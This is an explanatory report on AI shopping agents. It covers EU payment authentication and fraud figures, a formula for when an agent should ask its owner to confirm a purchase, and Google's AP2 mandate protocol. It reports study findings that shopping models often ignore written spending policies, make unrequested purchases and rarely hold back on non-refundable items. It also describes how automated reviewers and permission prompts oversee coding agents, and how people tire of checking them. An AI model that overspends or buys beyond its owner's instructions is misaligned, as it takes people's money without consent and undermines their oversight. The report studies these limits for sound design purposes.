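| Shop or acquirer did not support SCA | Acquirer, with the same possible claim on the shop |

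Under PSD2, a payer whose provider did not require SCA owes nothing for an unauthorised payment unless the payer acted fraudulently. After a successful SCA challenge, the customer may have to pay if the issuer shows that they authorised the payment or were grossly negligent. The EBA and ECB found that customers bore 38% of losses from card fraud in 2024 and about 85% of losses from fraudulent credit transfers. The two authorities suspect that some countries interpret "authorisation" and "gross negligence" in ways that disadvantage customers.

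When an agent buys a €480 flight, a challenge lets its owner object to the purchase, but the screen usually does not show that the flight leaves on the wrong day. A challenge is therefore a poor substitute for a confirmation, even though it interrupts the owner just as much.

### Fraud with and without SCA

Total payment fraud in the EEA was €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023. Card fraud accounted for €1.3 billion, or 0.033% of the value of card payments. Remote payments, such as online purchases, made up about 28% of card spending but 83% of card fraud.

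Card payments without SCA had twice the fraud rate of those with SCA when both the payer's and the shop's providers were in the EEA. When the shop's provider was outside the EEA, the rate without SCA was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

Fraud rates for remote card payments without SCA vary greatly with the reason for skipping it. The table gives the EBA and ECB's figures for the second half of 2024.

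| Reason for not applying SCA | Fraud as a share of value |
|---|---|
| Trusted payee on a list that the payer created | 0.02% |
| Secure corporate payment process | 0.02% |
| TRA | 0.08% |
| Low-value payment | 0.11% |
| Merchant-initiated payment | 0.12% |
| Recurring payment | 0.13% |
| Other reasons, including payments outside the rules | 0.16% |

Payments under the low-value exemption had a higher fraud rate than payments under TRA, even though TRA payments can be more than ten times as large. A small amount limits the loss from one payment, but it is weak evidence that the payment is genuine. Criminals may prefer small payments because they can pass without a check. The EBA and ECB give this as a possible reason for the high number of fraudulent card payments.

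The rate for payments to trusted payees is among the lowest in the table. Under this exemption, the payer passes SCA once to add a payee to a list, and later payments to that payee can skip the check. The rate fell from 0.10% in early 2022 to 0.02% by late 2024, so a list alone does not guarantee a low rate. Still, a household might reasonably trust an agent with its usual supermarket before trusting it with a shop that neither has used.

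French figures are a year more recent and separate payments that went through 3-D Secure from those that did not. Beau and Lasalle (2026), in *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel*, give these rates for online payments with French-issued cards, at home and abroad:

| Type of online card payment | Fraud per €100,000 in 2024 | Fraud per €100,000 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| With SCA | €91 | €83 |
| Exempt, through 3-D Secure | €54 | €52 |
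| Exempt, outside 3-D Secure | €386 | €305 |
| Merchant-initiated | €314 | €222 |
| All online card payments | €155 | €124 |

Payments exempted from SCA through 3-D Secure had less fraud than payments with SCA, while exempt payments outside 3-D Secure had several times more. The pattern is similar for payments within France, where the 2025 fraud rate was 0.03% for payments that skipped SCA through 3-D Secure, 0.06% for payments that passed SCA through it, and 0.13% for payments that used neither. OSMP concludes that the exemptions still identify the least risky payments.

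### Why these comparisons do not measure the effect of SCA

The French figures could arise even if checking a buyer's identity reduces fraud, because banks can apply SCA to the riskier payments. Suppose that SCA halves fraud on any payment, and that a bank has two groups of payments, with fraud rates of 0.16% and 0.04% without SCA. If the bank applies SCA only to the riskier group, that group's rate falls to 0.08%, which is still twice the rate of the exempt group.

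Credit transfers across the EEA also had higher fraud rates when they used SCA than when they were exempt. The EBA and ECB explain that many exempt transfers move money between one person's own accounts or use secure corporate systems, both of which give thieves little opportunity. Providers reserve SCA for larger or riskier transfers.

Selection can also exaggerate the benefit of SCA. If thieves move from payments with a challenge to those without one, fraud rises among the unchecked payments, so some of the twofold gap for cards could be fraud that SCA displaced rather than prevented. The missing check also can't fully explain the gap between payments inside and outside the EEA, because card payments to providers outside the EEA had much higher fraud rates even when they passed SCA.

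A bank could learn more by challenging a small random sample of the payments it would normally exempt. Because the sample is random, the challenged and unchallenged payments should otherwise be alike, so a difference in fraud between them would show the effect of the challenge. Comparing payments just below and just above a fixed ceiling would be less reliable, since a thief who knows the ceiling can choose an amount beneath it.

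SCA has a clearer limitation when the account holder makes the fraudulent payment. In a typical case, a caller pretends to work for the bank and persuades a customer to approve a transfer. The customer's identity and fingerprint are both genuine. This kind of manipulation accounted for 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in the EEA in 2024, up from 65% in 2023. When announcing the report, the EBA (2025) said SCA remained effective against the fraud it was designed for, but manipulation would need new measures.

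France has seen the same shift. OSMP puts manipulation fraud at €516 million in 2025, or 42% of all payment fraud, up from €384 million a year earlier. The figure is approximate because it counts all card fraud with SCA and all fraudulent online banking transfers as manipulation. The EBA and ECB now acknowledge in their report that an authenticated payment "cannot automatically be assumed to also have been authorised".

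### What an agent's record would measure

Under TRA, a provider earns a higher threshold by keeping fraud low, and the same principle could apply to agents. A new agent might have to ask about every purchase above €20. Its threshold could rise to €100 or €250 as evidence accumulated that it buys what people want, and would fall again if its record got worse.

The natural measure would be the wrong-purchase rate, which is the value of purchases users did not want divided by the total value of the agent's purchases. If €3,000 of €1 million in purchases were unwanted, the rate would be 0.3%. Like the fraud formula, this rate counts by value, so a wrong flight would weigh more than a wrong carton of milk.

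A bank's fraud rate might already capture some of these mistakes. If Taylor Wessing is right that a purchase outside the customer's criteria is unauthorised under PSD2, the size 24 shoes would count towards the rate. Suppose an issuer has €1 billion of remote card payments in a quarter and €500,000 of fraud, a rate of 0.05%. Agents make €20 million of those payments, and 1% of that €20 million goes on purchases outside their instructions. The extra €200,000 raises the rate to 0.07%. After two such quarters, the issuer would lose its €250 ceiling for every customer, including those who have never used an agent. The size 42 shoes in an unwanted orange would not count, because the agent followed its instructions.

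Wrong purchases are harder to identify than stolen-card fraud. A cardholder can usually say whether they made a payment. But someone who returns a pair of shoes may have received the wrong ones or changed their mind, and someone else may keep a mediocre purchase because returning it is too much trouble. Return figures would therefore include some purchases that the agent got right and miss others that it got wrong. A shop's 30-day return period would also delay the figures, much as late reports delay fraud figures.

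Confirmations could provide better evidence, because each time a user rejects a proposed purchase, the agent's maker learns about a mistake before any money is spent. But if the agent asks only about expensive or doubtful purchases, the sample will be unrepresentative, as it is for the SCA figures. Asking about a random one in twenty of the purchases below the threshold would give a fairer estimate, provided users read what they approve.

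One household makes too few purchases to establish a useful record. If an agent makes n purchases without a mistake, and mistakes are independent, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit of its error rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. An agent that makes three purchases a week makes 39 in a quarter, so a quarter without a mistake would show only that its error rate is probably below about 8%. Showing that the rate is below 0.13%, the most lenient limit for cards, would take roughly 2,300 purchases without a mistake, or almost fifteen years.

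The maker would have to pool the results of many users, as a bank does. At the same rate of buying, 100,000 households would make 3.9 million purchases a quarter. But the pooled record would describe the average household, and an agent that usually buys the right groceries might do badly for someone with several food allergies. A good record on groceries could also hide a poor one on flights unless the maker calculated separate rates, as providers do for cards and credit transfers. If the maker replaced the underlying AI model halfway through the quarter, part of the record would describe a model no longer in use.

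Several companies hold parts of the evidence. The agent's maker has the instructions and the rejected proposals, the shop has the returns, and the issuer has the disputed payments. The maker is best placed to calculate the rate, but it has a commercial interest in a low figure and fewer interruptions. Transaction risk analysis (TRA) rules limit a similar conflict of interest by requiring audits and making the provider responsible for fraud on the payments it exempts. An agent's maker, however, may pay nothing for a wrong purchase.

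It is unclear whether any agent scheme calculates such a rate or uses one to set thresholds. Visa's example of £30 per transaction is a preset amount. The European Commission's regulation requires providers to record fraud, average payment values and the use of exemptions, but has no category for purchases that an authenticated customer did not want. OSMP plans to examine the security of shopping through AI agents in its 2026–2027 programme. A security study could easily leave out cases like the orange shoes, which involve no theft.

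## At what amount asking the buyer is worth the interruption

Whether an agent should ask for confirmation depends on the purchase amount as well as the agent's error rate. Confirming a €480 flight takes the user about as much effort as confirming €28 of groceries, but it protects far more money. Weighing the money protected against the effort gives a formula for the confirmation threshold.

### A formula for the threshold

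Let A be the price of a purchase and p the chance that the purchase is wrong. If it is wrong, the user loses a share s of the price, after any refund or resale. When the agent asks, the user notices a mistake with probability d. Asking imposes a burden c on the user, in time and annoyance, whether or not the purchase is wrong.

If the agent buys without asking, the expected loss is p·s·A. If it asks, the user catches a fraction d of the mistakes, which saves p·s·d·A on average but costs c. Asking is worthwhile when

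p·s·d·A > c,

so the threshold is c / (p·s·d).

Suppose, using invented figures, that asking costs €0.50, 2% of purchases are wrong, a wrong purchase loses half its price, and the user catches 80% of mistakes. The threshold is then 0.50 / (0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8) = €62.50. If the user taps yes out of habit and catches only 20%, the threshold rises to €250. The savings below apply these figures to the household's week, and the agent should compare them with the €0.50 cost of asking.

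| Purchase | Expected saving if the user catches 80% | Expected saving if the user catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries, €28 | €0.22 | €0.06 |
| Shoes, €199 | €1.59 | €0.40 |
| Flight, €480 | €3.84 | €0.96 |

The agent should ask an attentive owner about the shoes and the flight, but an inattentive owner only about the flight. An inattentive owner approves nearly everything, so questions prevent few mistakes but take just as long to answer.

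The inattentive owner still loses more money. At the threshold, the expected loss on an unconfirmed purchase is c/d, which is about 63 cents for the attentive owner and €2.50 for the inattentive one. The TRA limits for cards imply a smaller tolerated loss of 5 to 15 cents on a payment at the ceiling.

Small errors in the inputs compound because the formula multiplies them. Doubling c and halving p, s and d would raise the threshold from €62.50 to €1,000. The formula is more useful for seeing what should raise or lower a threshold than for calculating one to the nearest euro.

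### The older version of the idea

Researchers were weighing the value of asking a user against the interruption long before AI agents could make purchases. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that scanned a user's email for meetings to schedule. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment, then did nothing, asked the user or went ahead, whichever had the highest expected value.

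This produces two probability thresholds, both of which users could set in LookOut. It did nothing below the lower one, acted above the higher one, and asked in between. Horvitz held the stakes fixed to find these thresholds, whereas the formula above gives a threshold in money for a fixed probability.

Horvitz's third option, doing nothing, also matters for a shopping agent. Suppose a correctly booked €480 flight saves the owner €20 worth of effort, and c, s and d keep their earlier values for an attentive owner. Asking for approval is better than simply buying once the chance of a mistake exceeds about 0.3%. Above about 29%, asking for approval is worse than doing nothing, because the proposal is too likely to be wrong to justify the owner's time and the risk of accidental approval. The agent should then keep searching or ask what the owner meant.

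### How likely a mistake is, and how much it loses

The value of p varies between purchases. If a repeat of last week's grocery order has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, its threshold is €625. If a pair of shoes from an unfamiliar brand has a 10% chance, its threshold is €12.50. An agent that used one threshold for both would ask too often about the groceries or not often enough about the shoes, and an amount between the two would cause both problems.

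Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, tested a way of asking for confirmation only when a mistake is likely. They gave 16 AI models invented shopping decisions based on real customers' reviews. In some, product information on the point the shopper cared about, such as whether the shoes ran narrow, was missing or contradictory. Before each purchase went through, a separate, cheaper model read the product information and triggered a confirmation if the information left that point unresolved.

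When the shopping models had their most permissive instructions, this method required 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if the buyer were asked about every purchase. It stopped every purchase that rested on weak evidence, while relying on each model's own assessment of the evidence would have caught only 60% of them. However, the researchers created the gaps in the evidence for the test, and gaps on real product pages may be harder to detect.

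The share of the price the buyer could lose varies at least as much. In the test, some items were returnable for about $8 in postage and others were final sale. If returning the household's €199 shoes costs €8, asking saves 0.02 × 0.8 × €8, or 13 cents, which is less than the 50 cents the interruption costs. If the shoes are final sale and useless to the owner, asking saves €3.18.

When a mistake costs a flat return fee, the purchase price doesn't affect whether the buyer should be asked. With an €8 fee, asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 7.8%, whether the shoes cost €50 or €500. An amount-based threshold therefore works best where the loss grows with the price, as with non-refundable travel, and worst where a cheap purchase can cause harm far greater than its price.

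One practical advantage of a monetary threshold is that the models obeyed it. When an item cost 20% more than the shopper's stated limit, the models bought it in only 0.4% of cases. They were much less careful about purchases that couldn't be refunded. Under the most permissive instructions, they held back on only 17% of final-sale clothes and 10% of non-refundable hotel rooms.

### What an interruption costs

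Answering a prompt takes little time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Those who had to approve every action spent 142 seconds on the prompts, or about 8 seconds per prompt. If their time is worth €20 an hour, a prompt costs about 4 cents, and the threshold in the illustration falls to around €5.50.

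Yan's participants were already at the screen, waiting for the next prompt, but an owner in a meeting has to notice the message, remember what they asked for, decide, and return to the meeting. The 50 cents in the illustration equals 90 seconds at the same hourly value, which seems reasonable for such an interruption but is a guess.

Asking can also make the user miss a deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the user will not reply before the €480 fare expires, and that the next fare is €40 higher. This adds €4 to the cost of asking, for a total of €4.50, which exceeds the expected saving of €3.84. If the expected loss from a late reply is always this proportion of the fare, asking is not worthwhile at any price, because the loss grows faster with the fare than the saving does. The agent would do better to look for a fare that the airline will hold.

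Broadcom's *Arcot 2026 Payments Report* provides some evidence of what happens when a check interrupts a purchase. In February 2026, 39.1% of payments through Broadcom's 3-D Secure service led to a challenge, and buyers passed 79.5% of the challenges, so about 8% of all the payments failed at that step.

Not all of these were lost customers, since thieves fail challenges too. Forter (2026), a fraud prevention company, attributes the other losses to customers who give up when the challenge appears and to challenges that break before the customer can finish. Most payment providers' reports record both as abandoned checkouts, together with customers who changed their minds. Random challenges could isolate the effect of SCA on lost sales as well as on fraud.

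Authentication challenges seem to disrupt purchases less when buyers are used to them. French issuers challenge cardholders twice as often as issuers in other markets do, according to *The conversion paradox* by the payment processor Stripe, yet French buyers pass most challenges and complete a high share of their purchases. Stripe attributes this partly to France's early adoption of chip-and-PIN cards. Regional figures are consistent with that explanation. The Paypers' *3-D Secure findings highlight missed opportunities for online merchants* gives a 3-D Secure success rate of 82% in Europe, where SCA is compulsory, and 61% in North America. Differences in banks' systems could also account for some of that gap.

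An owner who misses a prompt about the shoes can usually order them later, but a shop with a 20% margin may lose €40 of profit if the owner does not come back. A shop would therefore tend to set the threshold higher than the owner would, and so would an agent's maker that earned a commission on each sale.

### Whether the user notices the mistake

The best recent figures on how people respond to repeated prompts come from coding agents, which ask for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

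A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because users who read every prompt would approve the same share if the other 3% of commands were harmful. To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

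These figures probably exaggerate the problem for shopping. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, while a shopper would be risking their own money. A command is also harder to judge than a pair of shoes. Anthropic published the experiment when it announced that an automated check would replace most prompts, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the decline over a session is what one would expect if people get used to approving.

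Yan's experiment is closer to shopping, because the simulated agent tried to make two unrequested purchases, $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass. Of the 34 participants asked to approve each action, 12 allowed the insurance and 11 the lounge pass. For another 44 participants, an automated reviewer handled routine actions and passed doubtful ones to the participant. In that group, 22 allowed the insurance and 17 the lounge pass.

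A third group of 35 first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money. Thirty-one chose "ask" for spending. When prompted, 19 of the 31 approved the insurance, and 19 approved the lounge pass.

The table treats the share of people who refused as a rough estimate of d, and leaves the other illustrative inputs unchanged.

| Basis for d | d | Threshold |
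|---|---|---|
| Illustration, attentive user | 0.80 | €62.50 |
| Yan, unrequested purchases, every action approved individually | 0.66 | €76 |
| Yan, unrequested purchases, after writing an "ask" rule | 0.39 | €129 |
| Illustration, user with a habit of approving | 0.20 | €250 |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands early in a session | 0.17 | €294 |
| Anthropic, dangerous commands after 50 or more prompts | 0.05 | €1,000 |

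Yan's figures probably underestimate d, since some participants may have decided they wanted the insurance. The study also involved no real money.

The results also suggest that more prompts don't always mean less attention. People who saw all 18 prompts refused the unrequested purchases most often, while those with standing rules saw about 11 prompts on average and refused these purchases least often. Yan could not determine why. The comparison is not fully random, because people with standing rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", and Yan recruited some of them later. Eighteen prompts in one sitting may also be too few to create a habit.

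If prompts do wear down attention, each one makes the user worse at checking the others. Suppose the household's owner catches 80% of mistakes with one prompt a week, and five percentage points fewer with each additional prompt. The agent already asks about the €480 flight. A second prompt would reduce the expected saving on the flight by 24 cents, so the prompt's full cost is 74 cents. The purchase amount at which it becomes worthwhile rises from €67 to €99. The €199 shoes still justify a prompt, but the already weak case for asking about groceries gets weaker.

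### People draw the line in different places

Even with accurate values for p, s and d, one threshold would not suit everyone, because the same loss hurts some people more than others. A €50 loss may hurt a household with €150 left until payday three times as much as it hurts a wealthier one. Multiplying the loss by three lowers the threshold in the illustration from €62.50 to about €21, so the agent should also ask about the €28 of groceries.

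Shimizu and colleagues measured how much people disagree about what a shopping agent should do unprompted. Fifteen people played shoppers with given histories and chose the most the agent should do: buy, ask first or not buy at all. In the most favourable case, the item suited the shopper, the information was complete, the price was normal, returns were possible and stock was plentiful. Participants still rejected an automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgements, mostly in favour of asking first.

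Agreement across all the cases was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People agreed most about whether a purchase could be undone and least about price and taste, which is a problem for a threshold based on price.

The disagreement was partly systematic. A simple statistical model trained on 30 to 40 of one person's judgements predicted, with a median accuracy of 79%, whether that person would allow another automatic purchase. But participants allowed automatic buying in 50% of hotel cases and only 25% of clothing cases. For the one participant who judged every case, a model trained on clothing decisions predicted hotel decisions poorly, and vice versa. A household might therefore need separate thresholds for groceries, clothes and travel.

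The panel was small and came from the researchers' own network. It included two of the researchers, but excluding them did not change the main results. Nobody judged the same case twice, so it is uncertain how stable each person's threshold is.

### How much people say they would let an agent spend

In a survey by the website Exploding Topics, the most common amount people would let AI spend by itself was zero. The survey covered over 1,000 people, and its results were published in April 2026, according to WrittenlyHub's *77% Users Use AI To Shop But Won't Let It Spend*. TechWyse's *77% of US Consumers Now Use AI to Shop* reports that about 31% would let AI spend nothing by itself, 17% would set a limit of $20 and 21% a limit of $50. Only 12% were comfortable with more than $100 in a single transaction.

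People who expect to use agents accept somewhat higher limits. In an undated YouGov survey, 81% of likely adopters were uncomfortable with an agent spending more than $100 without authorisation, and 48% would not allow more than $25. A quarter of the men would allow more than $100.

Much higher figures usually measure something other than when buyers want to be asked. *The $200 checkout*, from the payment company Checkout.com, reports on a 2025 survey of 4,000 consumers. The average American was willing to spend up to $223 through an agent, and the average Briton up to £204.53. Someone could be willing to buy a $223 coat through an agent and still want to approve the purchase first.

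Surveys that ask only whether people would let an agent buy without approval give very different answers:

- Six in ten US consumers in a Visa survey would not allow AI to spend any amount without approval, according to Chain Store Age's *Visa: Consumers, businesses grow in acceptance of AI agents*.
- In a survey of more than 2,000 US consumers by the marketing agency Croud, 69% would let AI buy something without approving the individual transaction, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* (2026).
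- Accenture, a consultancy, surveyed 25,590 people. Only 9% would let an agent start and complete purchases without final approval, according to Blockport's *74% Trust AI to Shop, 9% Allow Fully Autonomous Purchases*, while 32% would let it choose within set limits if they approved the purchase before payment.
- ACI Worldwide, a payments company, commissioned a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers. Just 7% would allow purchases without approval under conditions set in advance, as Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, reports.

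The Visa and Croud results, 60% and 69%, add up to well over 100%, so they cannot both describe the same people answering the same question. The wording probably explains much of the gap. "Any amount without approval" suggests losing control of one's money, while letting AI buy "something" could mean a regular order of dishwasher tablets. The sponsors also sell payment or marketing services and may have reasons to prefer one framing.

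Under the formula, a $20 limit is reasonable for someone who expects about 6% of an agent's purchases to be wrong, if we keep the illustrative values for the other inputs and ignore the difference between dollars and euros. A limit of zero makes sense only if being asked is no burden to the user. That may be true for people who enjoy buying. ACI's Dan Coates told Sataua that "we want to be the ones to make that final click."

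Buyers may not behave as these answers suggest. Survey respondents do not have to deal with the prompts that a low limit would cause. Most have probably never used a shopping agent, and their limits may rise with experience or fall after one bad purchase. Mastercard expects consumers to grant agents more authority after repeated successful purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026).

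Anthropic found that 62% of its coding agent's users had either switched off permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Developers are not typical shoppers, and they receive far more prompts than a household would. But a shopper who answers "always ask me" in a survey might turn the prompts off after a month of approving groceries. Others may never touch the setting, just as most people never change their contactless limit.

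### Fewer prompts, or one careful approval

One response to fatigue is to ask less often and choose the moments better. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes this approach for the company's own coding agent. Low-risk everyday actions go ahead without interruption, and higher-risk ones stop for review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes using a separate AI agent, rather than a person, to approve or deny actions outside the coding agent's permitted area. With this reviewer, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often. It approves around 99% of the actions it reviews.

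Automated review can be much better than review by a tired person. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Adding the testers' decisions would have blocked only six more.

A similar check on purchases could compare the shoe size, travel date or price with the owner's instructions. If it removed half of all mistakes, p would fall from 2% to 1% and the threshold in the illustration would double to €125. It would do little to prevent mistakes like the orange shoes, because the owner never mentioned colour. The remaining confirmations would be more useful if they focused on matters of taste like this, which the owner can judge quickly.

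Timing also matters when one purchase depends on another. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) extended Horvitz's approach from single decisions to long tasks. They observed that people who find a mistake at the end look for the first wrong step, correct it and wait while the agent redoes the rest. Their method estimates how long this would take with each possible set of checkpoints and picks the fastest set.

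They tested it with 48 people on three simulated tasks, including filling a shopping cart. Checkpoints during the task reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The method minimises time, but the same logic applies to financial loss. If the household's agent will also book a €300 non-refundable hotel for the same dates as the €480 flight, a confirmation before the flight protects €780, and its expected saving rises from €3.84 to €6.24.

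The other response is to have the user carefully approve a set of limits once and let the agent work within them, which spreads the time spent on approval over many purchases. If setting the limits takes ten minutes, the user's time is worth €20 an hour, and the agent makes three purchases a week for a year, the approval costs about 2 cents per purchase.

People may also pay more attention to one large decision than to many small ones. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the difference could be that plans give people more to disagree with.

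But many people hesitate to commit themselves in advance. Across all four kinds of action in Yan's study, participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This may be because the rules were very broad. "Spend money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and the lounge pass nobody wanted. A rule such as "up to €40 for transport to the airport" would have been easier to accept. Some people might prefer a compromise in which the agent goes ahead unless they object. In a September 2025 survey of Canadians reported in Visa's *The rise of agentic AI*, 34% wanted human review of transactions above a certain amount, and 19% wanted spending notifications with time to veto.

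Agents do not always follow limits given only as written instructions. Shimizu and colleagues turned each participant's judgements into a short written policy and gave it to the shopping models. Without a policy, the models bought automatically in 39% to 87% of the cases where the participant would not have allowed it. With one, they did so in 11% to 48%. This strengthens the case for also setting limits on the card or wallet, which apply even when the model ignores its instructions.

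## Signed mandates that fix an agent's limit in advance

Shopping agents sometimes ignore limits given only as written instructions, so it helps if someone other than the agent checks each purchase. To allow this check, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns the user's limit into a mandate, a signed record that the shop and the payment firms compare with what the agent is trying to buy. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026.

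Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association best known for its sign-in standards. In *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, Google says it did this to keep AP2 independent of any one platform. According to the FIDO Alliance, a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is writing specifications for agent purchases, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the standard for defining consent and Verifiable Intent as the standard for proving it afterwards. The work was still under way in September 2026, according to McConvey (2026) in *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*.

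The latest version in AP2's documentation is 0.2. Google's sample agents use mock payment providers, and there is little record of how AP2 performs with real shoppers, so what follows is mostly about its design.

### When the user is there to sign

AP2 uses two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the wallet or other firm that supplies the payment details, and to the merchant's payment processor. If the household's owner is present when the agent finds the €199 shoes, the purchase runs as follows:

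1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of the items and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
3. A screen called the trusted surface shows the mandates to the owner, who approves them, for instance with a fingerprint.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
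5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the basket and starts the payment.
6. The merchant's processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates are closed because they cover one finished checkout. The owner's approval in step 3 is both an authentication and a confirmation. The checkout mandate also names the items, which SCA leaves out. The issuer may still require a 3-D Secure challenge afterwards, and the owner then has to respond a second time.

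When the user is present, this adds little to an ordinary online checkout, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* acknowledges that an ordinary checkout can often replace it. The signed mandates are mainly useful as evidence if the user later disputes the purchase.

### When the user has left

A user who will be away at the time of purchase signs open mandates, which set conditions instead of listing a finished basket. The agent first repeats back its interpretation of the user's request. The user then approves the conditions on the trusted surface, again with a fingerprint or similar check. Each open mandate includes the agent's public key, so another program that copied the mandate could not use it.

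When the agent finds something suitable, the merchant signs the basket as before. The agent then drafts closed mandates, signs them with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The credential provider compares the payment with the user's payment conditions, and the merchant compares the basket with the checkout conditions. If either doesn't recognise a condition, it must treat that condition as failed. Both must use ordinary, predictable code for these comparisons, even if they use a language model elsewhere in the sale.

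The agent shows each party only the conditions that party needs. The price limit is in the payment mandate, which the merchant doesn't need to see before it names its price. A merchant that knew a customer would pay $200 would have less reason to charge $150. The merchant's processor may see the limit later, but by then the merchant has signed the price. A merchant that processes its own payments could still save the limit for the customer's next visit.

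An open mandate normally covers one purchase. The agent may not use it for a second attempt until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed.

### The conditions on money

AP2 defines several conditions that limit how much an agent can spend, and when:

| Condition | What the user approves | When a payment passes |
|---|---|---|
| Amount range | A currency, a maximum and, optionally, a minimum | It is in that currency and within the range |
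| Budget | A currency and a maximum total | This payment plus all earlier ones under the mandate do not exceed the maximum |
| Recurrence | A frequency, from "on demand" to annual, and optionally a maximum number | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the number is within the limit |
| Execution date | An earliest date, a latest date or both | The payment date is between them |
| Expiry | A time at which the mandate ends | The mandate has not expired |

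The amount range limits a single payment, while the budget limits the total when the user lets the agent reuse a mandate. Unlike the EU's running counters, the budget includes the payment under consideration, so the last payment cannot push the total over the limit. The budget also never resets, so $1,000 with a monthly frequency means $1,000 over the life of the mandate, not $1,000 a month.

Suppose the household lets its agent order groceries once a week, up to 12 times, for at most €35 an order and €350 in total. At the usual €28, all 12 orders go through and cost €336. If the agent spends €35 every time, the budget runs out after ten orders. With a maximum of c per payment, n payments and a total budget of B, the agent can spend at most the smaller of B and n × c. Here that is €350, because 12 × €35 is €420.

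The recurrence rule is less exact. A payment passes if the maximum number is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences", but the documentation does not define whether the current payment is one of them. If it isn't, a limit of 12 allows a thirteenth order. The EU's five-payment counter has the same ambiguity. In this example the budget would block the extra order, since another €28 would bring the total to €364. It is also unclear whether "weekly" requires seven full days between orders or only a new calendar week, which would let the agent order on Sunday and again on Monday.

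AP2 recommends that a mandate expire after the shortest time in which the agent can finish the task. This suits a one-off purchase better than a standing grocery order, which needs a mandate lasting months. For longer mandates, the documentation advises agent makers to notify users of purchases and let them manage active mandates.

### A $199 shoe under a $200 limit

AP2's documentation includes a complete example of a purchase made while the user is absent. The agent has an hour to buy the user one pair of gold limited-edition trainers, in a women's size 9, from a shop called Demo Merchant.

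| Condition in the open mandates | What the agent presents | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of the named shoe | One pair of that shoe | Merchant |
| Only Demo Merchant | Demo Merchant | Merchant and credential provider |
| $0 to $200 | $199 | Credential provider |
| Payment must belong to this checkout mandate | Matching hash | Credential provider and processor |
| Expires after one hour | Signed within 20 seconds | Merchant and credential provider |

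Every condition holds, so the purchase goes through without further confirmation from the user. If the merchant had added a pair of socks to the basket, the purchase would have failed even if the total were below $200, because the items must match the list exactly.

The example leaves the agent very little to decide. The product code fixes the colour and the size, so the agent could buy the orange shoes or the size 24 shoes only if the wrong code was already in the mandate when the user approved it. The user has agreed to a particular shoe from a particular shop for no more than $200, which is nearly the same as confirming the purchase up to an hour early.

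A user who wants the agent to choose has to loosen the conditions. One way is to list several acceptable products and let the agent pick one. But the listed conditions can't express a request such as "running shoes in size 42", so the agent would have to find the matching product codes before the user signs, which is much of the work the user wanted to delegate. The other way is to leave out the item condition, which would let the agent buy anything Demo Merchant sells for up to $200.

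The amount a user can sensibly approve in advance therefore depends on the mandate's other conditions. Naming the exact product makes a mistake less likely, so the agent can spend more before it is worth asking the user to confirm. A $200 limit may be cautious for a specific pair of shoes but too risky for "something nice from this shop".

### The same shoe at $205

Now suppose the merchant adds $6 for delivery, bringing the total to $205. The agent submits a payment of 20,500 cents under a mandate with a maximum of 20,000. The credential provider finds that the amount is out of range, so it issues no payment token and returns a receipt containing an error. The next step depends on which error the provider returns.

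An "unresolved constraint" error is meant for cases where the checker does not recognise a condition or cannot verify that the purchase meets it. The agent can respond by bringing the user back. The trusted surface then shows the finished $205 checkout. If the user approves, the purchase continues as it would if the user had been present from the start, so the $200 limit blocks the purchase only until the user confirms it.

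An "invalid mandate" error means that the mandate does not authorise the purchase, and it is terminal. This error seems to fit a $205 payment under a $200 limit better than "unresolved constraint" does, since the provider knows that the condition failed. But AP2's account of the two flows presents the "unresolved constraint" error as the way to move a purchase from the flow for absent users to the one for present users. The documentation does not make clear which error a price above the limit should produce, so two providers could both follow it and return different errors for the same purchase.

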